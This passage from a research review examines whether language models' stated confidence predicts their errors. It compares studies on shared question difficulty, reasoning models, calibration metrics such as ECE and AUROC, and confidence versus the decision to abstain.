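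The range of difficulty matters even more. A reasoning model might keep the same relationship between confidence and true probability, with the same noise, on a benchmark where its chance of success averages 90% with a standard deviation of only 5 points. The correlation between its confidence and true probability would then fall from 0.94 to about 0.43, because the noise would be large compared with the differences between questions. Multiplying by 0.05 ÷ 0.30 gives a correlation with outcomes of 0.07. Studies could therefore report correlations as different as 0.94 and 0.07 for confidence of the same quality, depending on the benchmark and on whether they compare confidence with true probability or with outcomes.

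LifeEval also tests an easier skill than finding errors in reasoning. The uncertainty is about the world, and a model can judge from the question how large it is. When a model makes a mistake partway through a proof, the problem statement gives no similar indication that the answer may be wrong.

### Questions that are hard for every model

Some maths problems are hard for most models, and a model may recognise such a problem from its wording or topic. Its confidence would then be lower on the questions it tends to get wrong, even if it never checked its own work. This shared difficulty can make confidence correlate with correctness even if the model has no information specific to itself.

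In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics and asked models to estimate their chance of solving each problem, without solving it. They defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of the other models that got it wrong. Models tended to give lower estimates for more difficult problems, with average rank correlations of 0.39 on one set and 0.29 on the other.

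When the same models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5, the correlations were higher, at 0.47 and 0.39. They were higher still for the length of a model's solution (0.57 and 0.49) and for the amount of disagreement between its answers to seven rewordings of a problem (0.53 and 0.56). This disagreement correlated with the other models' failures even on problems that the model itself had solved (0.42 and 0.55). A model's behaviour on a problem therefore helps predict how other models will do, and the number it states captures only some of that information.

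#### Yes-or-no judgements from 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked whether models' judgements of their own ability still contain any information after removing the difficulty that questions share across models. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer. On the factual benchmark SQuAD, for example, they removed the passage containing the answer, asked whether the model could answer without it, and also tested whether it could.

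Comparing yes-or-no judgements from different models raises a statistical problem. Two models could rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty and still give different judgements on 70 of them, if model A outputs "yes" for the easiest 90 and model B only for the easiest 20.

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 20 | 70 |
| A says no | 0 | 10 |

The ordinary correlation is (0.20 − 0.90 × 0.20) ÷ √(0.90 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.17. It is this low only because the models have different thresholds for answering "yes". If both had answered "yes" to the same number of questions, the correlation would have been 1.

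Tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, corrects for this. It assumes that each judgement comes from a hidden continuous score with a bell-shaped distribution, and that a model answers "yes" when the score passes the model's threshold. Each model's share of "yes" answers determines its threshold. The method then finds the correlation between the two hidden scores that best reproduces the four cells of the table. In this example, the empty cell pushes the estimate to 1.

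Moran and Whiting used these correlations to look for a common scale behind the models' judgements. On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the hidden scores. The models mostly agreed about which factual questions were hard, but differed in how readily they answered "yes". The analysis assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which did not hold on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

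#### Does the link collapse, or does the filter shrink it?

A second scale summarises which questions the models got right. Moran and Whiting scored each question on both scales and correlated the scores. The correlation measures how well the models, as a group, predicted which questions they would answer correctly. On SQuAD it was 0.59.

They then kept only the contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of models said "yes" and between 10% and 90% were right. The correlation fell to 0.23 on SQuAD and close to zero on several other benchmarks. They conclude that confidence and performance agree mainly on questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong.

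But removing the extremes of two variables lowers their correlation even when the relationship between them is the same across their whole range. The last column gives the correlation that would remain if the two scores had a joint normal distribution and the filter removed the outer third of questions on each scale.

| Benchmark | All questions | Contested questions | Expected from the filter alone |
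|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

The average is 0.10 for the contested questions and 0.11 in the last column, so the filter could account for almost all of the drop. But if the filter removed only the outer fifth on each scale, the expected average would be 0.16, and some of the drop would be real. Removing a third seems plausible for SQuAD, where the common scales are strong, so many questions should fall near 0% or 100%.

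Moran and Whiting found a contrary result when they told models that they had answered correctly with help and asked whether they could have done so without it. On MATH, filtering barely changed the correlation for this question, from 0.36 to 0.34. Overall, the drop is weak evidence that confidence fails on contested questions. The filter also discards cases that matter to users, since a "no" on a question that nearly all models fail is a useful warning.

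#### Whose ability does a model describe?

Moran and Whiting's comparisons between pairs of models are more convincing. If model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't, A should do better on that question. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the difference in confidence doesn't predict the difference in performance. Tau averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. On every benchmark except MATH, even this small effect disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy.

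MATH had a higher average, 0.072, and the effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one other model. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting set this aside because they wanted self-knowledge that doesn't require an attempt. For finding errors, though, a judgement based on an attempt is just as good, and probably better.

They also compared a model's own judgement, averaged over 20 runs, with the consensus, meaning the share of all the models that said "yes". For GPT-4o on MATH, its own judgement predicted its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.63, and the consensus did so with 0.74. The consensus did better in six of seven comparisons and was almost equal in the seventh. This doesn't prove that models have no knowledge of their own abilities, because repeating a question to one model averages out only its random variation,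 while polling many models can also average out each model's consistent mistakes.

Difficulty shared across models is enough to flag questions that need checking, and most of the models' own judgements had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.73. It is much less useful for deciding which of two equally accurate models should answer a question, because both will express low confidence on the same ones.

### The same models under two tests

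Two datasets with 20 models in common suggest that a model's discrimination score depends heavily on the test.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions on topics such as made-up words, false beliefs and comparisons of quantity. After answering each question, the model had to keep or withdraw its answer and then say whether it would bet on being right. A model whose decisions track correctness should withdraw a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

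*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) withdraws an earlier result for DeepSeek-R1. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) had reported a correlation of −0.80 between keeping an answer and being right, which would mean that R1 tended to keep wrong answers and withdraw right ones. But R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions. The test software recorded these refusals as answers that R1 had kept and bet on, and the grader marked them wrong. The grader had also rejected many correct answers because of their notation. The corrected analysis therefore uses only the 452 questions with two fixed options.

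The other dataset is *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, in which 33 models answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions each and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table compares seven of the models that took both tests.

| Model | Errors on the battery | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | r on the battery | AUROC on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 20 | 20% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.697 |
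| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 60% | 19% | 0.29 | 0.767 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 55% | 29% | 0.20 | 0.505 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 39% | 13% | 0.19 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 138 | 41% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.498 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 100% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 4% | 4% | 0.00 | 0.765 |

R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, including all six errors. Six errors are too few to show whether its withdrawals track correctness, but the withdrawals are useless as a filter because they discard 95% of its right answers. On MMLU, its stated confidence was among the better signals of correctness. These results are compatible because a keep-or-withdraw decision shows only which side of one threshold an answer falls on, and R1's threshold put nearly all its answers on the withdraw side. A numerical score lets the user choose the threshold.

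Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, keeping nearly every answer, and its confidence scores on MMLU were also informative. The small Gemma models showed the reverse pattern, in that their decisions on the battery tracked correctness to some extent but their stated confidence on MMLU was close to useless.

GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar correlations on the battery but would suit different users. GLM-5 withdrew seven answers, four of them wrong, and kept its other 16 errors. Haiku withdrew 106, 28 of them wrong, and kept 19 errors. GLM-5's list of withdrawn answers would be better for a user with little time for checking, and Haiku's for one who needs to catch most of the errors.

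Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between AUROC on the battery and AUROC on MMLU was 0.00. This estimate is imprecise, since a true correlation of about 0.4 could easily produce it in a sample of 20. The battery scores are also noisy, because half of the models made fewer than 35 errors, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Still, AUROC on MMLU was stable when the format stayed the same, with a correlation of 0.88 across these 20 models between the atlas and a second sample of MMLU questions. The battery and the atlas differ in both their questions and their way of asking, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

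#### Corrections to the atlas and the screening test

The atlas had a data problem of its own. GPT-oss-120B often gave no readable confidence, and the software filled in 50 for 980 of its 1,500 answers. This produced an AUROC of 0.530, which the atlas first presented as a distinct kind of failure. On the 518 answers with a genuine score and a readable choice, the AUROC was 0.800. (Those answers aren't a random sample, so the true figure for all 1,500 could be different.)

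Cacioli has also revised the validity test that all seven small models failed on trivia questions. The original validation was close to circular, because the test and the outcome it was supposed to predict both came from the same responses. In the revised version, users choose the cut-off between high and low confidence to suit their purpose. With a cut-off of 50, 24 of the 33 models in the atlas fail because they almost never state a confidence below 50, whereas 28 pass with a cut-off of 90. Passing means only that the cut-off separates right from wrong answers better than chance.

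### Pooling questions, benchmarks and models

A benchmark's overall AUROC can hide large differences between topics. In the atlas, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine and 0.485, slightly worse than chance, on natural science. Averaged over the 33 models, topics differ less, from 0.750 on applied subjects to 0.655 on formal reasoning. Most individual models' topic profiles are too noisy to use. When Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, the median correlation between a model's profiles in the two halves was only 0.16.

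The results of Michael and colleagues show how large a correlation pooling benchmarks can create with real models. Across their six question sets, the correlation between a model's average confidence and its accuracy ranges from 0.25 for Claude Haiku 3 to 0.95 for OpenAI's o3. Suppose o3 had stated its actual average confidence for each set on every question in that set. Its confidence would then be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones within a set, but pooling equal numbers of questions from the six sets would still produce a correlation of 0.48 between confidence and correctness. For Haiku, the correlation would be 0.12.

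Those two numbers measure a real difference between the models. On average, o3 is less confident on the kinds of task where it is less reliable, while Haiku's average confidence hardly changes from one kind of task to another.

A third kind of correlation compares models on a single benchmark, and it can be positive or negative. On the LSAT logic puzzles, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eleven models is 0.65. Four models got more than 95% of the puzzles right and averaged 94% confidence. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. On the science questions, where all eleven models scored between 91% and 98%, the correlation is −0.15.

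Even the 0.65 figure is a poor guide to choosing between two particular models. The smallest Llama stated an average confidence of 89% on the logic puzzles and got 34% of them right, while o3 stated 82% and got 97% right. If the answers from just these two models were pooled, confidence would correlate negatively with correctness, even if each model were somewhat less confident when it was wrong.

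AUROC can also rise from one model to its successor without any improvement in how the model judges its errors. On MMLU, it rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The older model made 321 errors with a confidence of 70 or more. The newer one answered 83% of those questions correctly, but on the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's. AUROC rose mainly because the newer model no longer made most of these confident errors.

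Anthropic's Claude Opus improved differently. Its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between versions 4.1 and 4.5. Version 4.5 corrected only 35% of version 4.1's 80 confident errors, but its confidence on the rest was 7.9 points lower. The two families also differed on questions that the older model had answered correctly and a newer one got wrong. Gemma 4's confidence averaged 91% on its 32 new errors, while Claude Opus 4.7's averaged 72% on its 31.

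## Experiments that switch reasoning on or lengthen it

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than other models did on LifeEval, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning itself. Two more direct studies seem to contradict each other. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models often state more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that longer reasoning makes them more overconfident.

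### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall, and the other four contain multiple-choice questions on mathematics and other subjects. Each model solved each question, assessed its confidence and then chose one of ten phrases to express it, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

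A comparison counted as a win only if ECE, Brier score and AUROC were all better. By that rule the total number of wins should be 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on one of the maths sets (0.105 against 0.094). More seriously, the main results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical to three decimal places on every question set, which is probably a copying error. A further test, using confidence phrases without numbers attached, gives separate results for Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the model. Switching reasoning on raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.710 on NonambigQA.

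Without Qwen3, the reasoning models' ECE was lower by 0.10 on average, but their AUROC was higher by only 0.04. Greater accuracy explains part of the fall in ECE. On one set of maths questions, the ordinary version of LG's EXAONE got 34% right with an ECE of 0.336, and the reasoning version got 57% right with an ECE of 0.205. For an overconfident model, accuracy plus ECE gives a rough estimate of average confidence, which was about 68% for the ordinary version and 78% for the reasoning version. The reasoning version was therefore more confident, but less overconfident because its accuracy had risen by more than its confidence.

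Higher accuracy can't explain the gains on the factual questions. The reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% of NonambigQA questions correctly, compared with 64% for its counterpart GLM-4, yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

How much reasoning improves calibration relative to discrimination depends on how the model is asked to state its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for only a probability on the factual questions, reasoning raised AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15, but worsened ECE in three of them. On factual questions, the gain in discrimination is therefore more robust than the gain in calibration.

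On the multiple-choice sets, AUROC was lower with reasoning in three comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to ordinary models' tendency to state 95% when their answer is among the options and 85% when they have to settle for the nearest one. They say that using only two levels of confidence gives these models an unearned advantage. But AUROC counts ties as half, so using two levels is no advantage in itself. When a model can't find its answer among the options, that is a real sign of a mistake, although open-ended questions don't provide it.

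### Which parts of the working matter

To find out what produced the gains, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on the factual questions and asked the model again for an answer and a confidence level. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to remove hedges such as "maybe", or to cut alternatives and backtracking so that only the steps supporting the final answer remained.

| Working available to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
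|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most. This holds for calibration, since removing them made ECE about as bad as with no reasoning. But the linear reasoning that remained kept about half of the AUROC gain on TriviaQA and more than four-fifths on NonambigQA, so much of the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones doesn't depend on backtracking.

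Removing the hedges made calibration worse but raised AUROC. Hedges seem to lower confidence in general without helping to identify errors. However, GPT-4.1 may have been able to answer many of the questions itself, and could have written more firmly where the original answer was right, which would also raise AUROC. Althoubi's results for Qwen3-8B's working on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, are compatible with the first explanation. The number of hedges predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after adjusting for response length. Long responses contain more hedges, and the model tends to write more on problems it gets wrong.

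Reasoning step by step helps even models without special training for it. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of a reasoning model's step-by-step reasoning into the prompt, AUROC on the factual questions rose by 0.04 to 0.17 in three ordinary models. They also stopped models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on, but the ordinary models' did not. Adding "Wait" at the end, to make a reasoning model continue past its natural stopping point, brought no reliable further improvement.

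### Longer reasoning and confident errors

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini on five question sets. All four models got more than 90% right on ARC-Challenge (school science) and on selected subjects from MMLU, but less than 40% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-4 had trouble with. The other two sets were GPQA, on graduate-level science, and StrategyQA, whose questions take several unstated steps. The study didn't include any non-reasoning models, so it can't show whether reasoning makes calibration better or worse.

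It does compare low, medium and high reasoning effort, but only for Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If those are percentage points, average confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by twice as much. On StrategyQA, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more. More reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average across all five sets. The warning about overconfidence therefore applies mainly where the extra reasoning doesn't produce more right answers.

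The clearest evidence for that warning comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because accuracy on them is zero, ECE equals average confidence, so both models became more confident in answers that stayed wrong. Anyone who accepts all answers above a fixed confidence cut-off would let more of these errors through. But discrimination depends on the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, and confidence in right answers may have risen by as much or more. Mei and colleagues report neither that change nor AUROC.

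Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that longer reasoning increased overconfidence, but they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a different task. The model read statements from United Nations climate reports and guessed whether experts had labelled their confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. With more reasoning, its guesses became too high. This result shows overconfidence about climate science, but provides little evidence about whether Gemini can tell when its own answers are wrong.

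#### The correlation between accuracy and ECE

Mei and colleagues also correlated each model's accuracy with its ECE across the five question sets. The correlation was −1 for Gemini, about −0.96 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.69 for Claude. They took this as a sign that stated confidence is untrustworthy where accuracy is low, but most of the correlation arises because ECE is itself calculated from accuracy.

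If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence it uses, the gaps in the ECE formula all have the same sign and add up to

ECE = mean C − p

where C is stated confidence and p is accuracy. A model that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.50 at 40% accuracy and 0.10 at 80% accuracy. Its ECE falls in a straight line as accuracy rises, so the correlation is exactly −1.

The same happens when confidence does follow difficulty, but not closely enough. Suppose that mean C = a + b·p, so that b measures how far confidence moves with accuracy. Then

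ECE = a − (1 − b)·p

and the correlation is −1 for any b below 1. A model whose average confidence is 50% plus half its accuracy has an ECE of 0.30 at 40% accuracy and 0.10 at 80%. It adjusts to difficulty much better than a model that always states 90%, but has the same correlation.

In the results of Yoon and colleagues, the confidence of the reasoning model GLM-Z1 followed the difficulty of the question sets more closely than that of its non-reasoning counterpart, GLM-4. Across six question sets, ECE fell by 6.1 points for GLM-Z1 and 9.3 points for GLM-4 for each 10-point rise in accuracy. These slopes are more informative than the correlations between accuracy and ECE, which make the two models look equally bad (−0.96 for GLM-Z1 and −0.98 for GLM-4).

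Neither the correlation nor the slope shows whether confidence picks out individual errors, because ECE doesn't measure discrimination.

Mei and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that a model whose confidence is always high will have a lower ECE when it is more accurate. But they treat a correlation near zero as a sign of a well-calibrated model. A model whose ECE rose only from 0.01 to 0.03 as questions got harder could have a correlation of −1 and still be very well calibrated.

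### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, keeping the model, prompt and grading the same. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. These comparisons produced half of the study's 74,944 answers, and the rest came from other models.

The main measurement is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. For a problem with n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular answer a, it is

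Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

summed over the different wrong answers. If five of the eight attempts are wrong and three of those say 12 while two say 15, the chance is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.40.

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500, for example, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. Reasoning also eliminates many errors, so those that remain might come from a different set of problems. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that each model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and the chance still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. Several of the individual differences could be due to luck, so the evidence is the consistent rise across comparisons.

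This makes agreement between samples weaker evidence that an answer is right. On MATH-500, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better with reasoning off (for the smaller model, an AUROC of 0.952, against 0.918 with reasoning on). The difference was larger when the other four benchmarks were pooled (0.869 against 0.805), but pooling probably exaggerates it. The smaller model's accuracy varied more between benchmarks with reasoning off (19% to 76%) than with it on (63% to 90%), so differences between benchmarks had more effect on the pooled AUROC. On GPQA-Diamond alone, the two modes were almost equal, even though lucky guesses limit the achievable AUROC more with reasoning off. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was clearly more informative with reasoning off.

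With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right still fell from 37% to 14%, so agreement among attempts could mislead on far fewer problems.

#### Token probability after reasoning

Althoubi also reports that a higher token probability for the final answer predicts correctness with reasoning off and error with it on, but the evidence for this is limited. It comes from a linear formula that combines six signals, including agreement and length, to predict correctness on MATH-500. For the smaller model, the weight on token probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. For the larger model, the weight was negative in both modes.

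A negative weight means that higher token probability goes with more errors among answers that are equal on the other five signals. Token probability on its own could still correlate positively with correctness. For example, suppose correctness has a correlation of 0.5 with agreement and 0.2 with token probability, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. With both signals on the same scale, the best weight for token probability is (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = −0.16. The study also gives no margins of error for its weights.

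Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, provide more direct evidence that reasoning distorts token probability. They had seven ordinary chat models answer more than 15,000 MMLU questions, once with a letter alone and once after reasoning step by step. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen letter rose in all seven models, and it rose more when the letter was wrong. (The probabilities of right answers were already higher, so they had less room to rise.) On questions where a model chose the same letter both times, accuracy couldn't change, but ECE still rose in every model, for example from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

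This is probably because the model has usually chosen an option in its reasoning before it writes the answer letter. The letter's probability then mostly measures whether it fits the preceding text, so a fluent but mistaken argument can give the wrong letter a probability close to 1.

Althoubi didn't ask for stated confidence, so none of these results measure it. A model could state lower confidence because its reasoning went badly, even if that reasoning made it almost certain to choose a particular answer. Some evidence suggests that stated confidence and token probability do diverge. In the non-reasoning models tested in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, recalibrated token probability was consistently better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. In reasoning models, stated confidence was better in four of seven comparisons.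 That could mean that reasoning improves stated confidence, or only that it makes token probability worse.

### Differences between tasks and models

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared three models that share a base model but were trained differently. Qwen2.5-32B is an ordinary chat model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Skywork-32B is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with further reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics. The table shows the results for stated confidence.

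| Question set | AUROC, Qwen2.5 | AUROC, R1-Distill | AUROC, Skywork | ECE, Qwen2.5 | ECE, R1-Distill | ECE, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.556 | 0.777 | 0.876 | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.665 | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 |
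| FreshQA (factual) | 0.732 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
| SimpleQA (factual) | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |

On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5's confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while Skywork's was good. The improvement on AIME is less certain because Qwen2.5 got only about 29 of 300 attempts right. On SimpleQA, how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones didn't change, and R1-Distill was the worst calibrated of the three models.

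Yoon and colleagues found the opposite result on factual questions with the same two models, Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.129 to 0.042. Question difficulty explains much of the difference. The models got about 72% of TriviaQA right but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA. R1-Distill's stated confidence on TriviaQA was rarely below 55%. A model whose confidence never falls below 55% can be well calibrated at 72% accuracy, but at 7% accuracy its ECE must be at least 0.48.

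The ECE for the factual sets also depends on which questions each model chose to answer, because Zeng and colleagues left out unanswered ones. Qwen2.5 declined to answer 2,492 factual questions and R1-Distill only 76. On the questions that both answered, the gap in ECE was modest (0.591 against 0.640). On those that only R1-Distill answered, it was right 3.7% of the time and its ECE was 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%. R1-Distill therefore gave confident, mostly wrong answers to questions on which Qwen2.5's refusal was a useful warning.

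This isn't true of every reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model of the same size, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), reasoning made one model 4 to 13 points better at declining unanswerable questions about videos, but made another worse.

#### Confidence before and after solving

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) also tested the effect of working through a problem, by asking models for their confidence before and after. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first estimated their chance of success on each problem without attempting it, then solved it, and then rated their answer. The problems were 500 mathematics questions, 400 logic puzzles and 750 trivia questions.

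| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |

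Claude's forecasts on mathematics were no better than chance, but its ratings after solving were good. On logic puzzles, its calibration got clearly worse after solving. Its AUROC also fell on the puzzles, but that fall and all of GPT-5.4's gains in AUROC could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap.

Kale limited each reply to 450 tokens, which is very short for a hard puzzle. Some solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer, in which case the model was rating an unfinished solution. The result for Claude on logic is therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself creates false certainty.

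According to *CALIBER* (2026), the rating given before reasoning measures the model's confidence that it can solve the question, while the rating given afterwards measures its confidence that this particular answer is right. AUROC may therefore be higher after solving because the model has had a chance to check its answer, not because it judges its own ability better.

### How far the findings fit together

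Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. Their findings can both be right if most of the benefit comes before the model would naturally stop reasoning. That is consistent with the finding that adding "Wait" to lengthen the reasoning did not help.

More thinking can also raise a model's confidence in wrong answers while making its confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On Hu and colleagues' trick questions about scientists, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence in wrong answers, as Mei and colleagues would predict, but raised confidence in right answers by more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap between the two shrank. The questions a model gets wrong at high thinking differ from those it gets wrong at low thinking and are probably harder, so these changes don't show how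 more thinking affects confidence in any particular wrong answer.

Training on another model's reasoning greatly improved discrimination on logic puzzles but not on SimpleQA. Difficulty and the choice of metric don't fully explain this difference, because discrimination was measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on accuracy in the way ECE does. Reasoning may help more on puzzles because working through one can expose a contradiction, while thinking longer about a date it can't recall gives the model nothing to check its answer against.

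It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps a model identify its own errors in mathematics and logic. Mei and colleagues varied reasoning length but did not measure discrimination. Althoubi did not ask for stated confidence when measuring discrimination. Answering the question would require measuring AUROC for one model's stated confidence on the same problems at several reasoning lengths.

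## What the stated number follows inside the model

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, finds that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether the model will later keep its answer than of whether the answer is correct.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

In Kumaran's experiment, a model answers a question and then, in a separate call, rates its confidence using one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. In neither call is it told what comes next. The model then sees the question and its answer again and must either commit, which shows the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know". In the standard wording, the model is told that some questions have no correct option and that it should abstain if it sees no clearly correct answer.

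Four models did this without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, with four answer options added to each, and from the science and engineering parts of MMLU-Pro. Token probability here means the probability of the chosen option, rescaled using a separate set of questions. The table shows each signal's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Stated number | Stated phrase | Token probability |
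|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.507 | 0.533 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.606 | 0.587 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.629 | 0.557 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.507 | 0.597 | 0.671 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.502 | 0.637 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.714 |

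Token probability's lead over stated numbers was greatest for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where 292 of the 296 readable numbers were 100, although only 60% of those answers were right. This is the same saturation that Cacioli counted in much smaller models. The model's phrases were more informative than its numbers, and its token probabilities were better still. (The three results cover somewhat different questions, because many replies contained no readable rating.)

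Models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in all eight cases, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Kumaran calculated a second AUROC for how well confidence separated the answers a model kept from those it withheld. For GPT-4o's stated confidence on SimpleQA, this was 0.84, compared with 0.61 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, wording and rating format, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the decision to keep or withhold an answer than for correctness. For token probability in the non-reasoning models, the average difference was only 0.015.

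Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but stated confidence still predicted whether the model abstained much better than whether its answer was correct.

### What a threshold alone could produce

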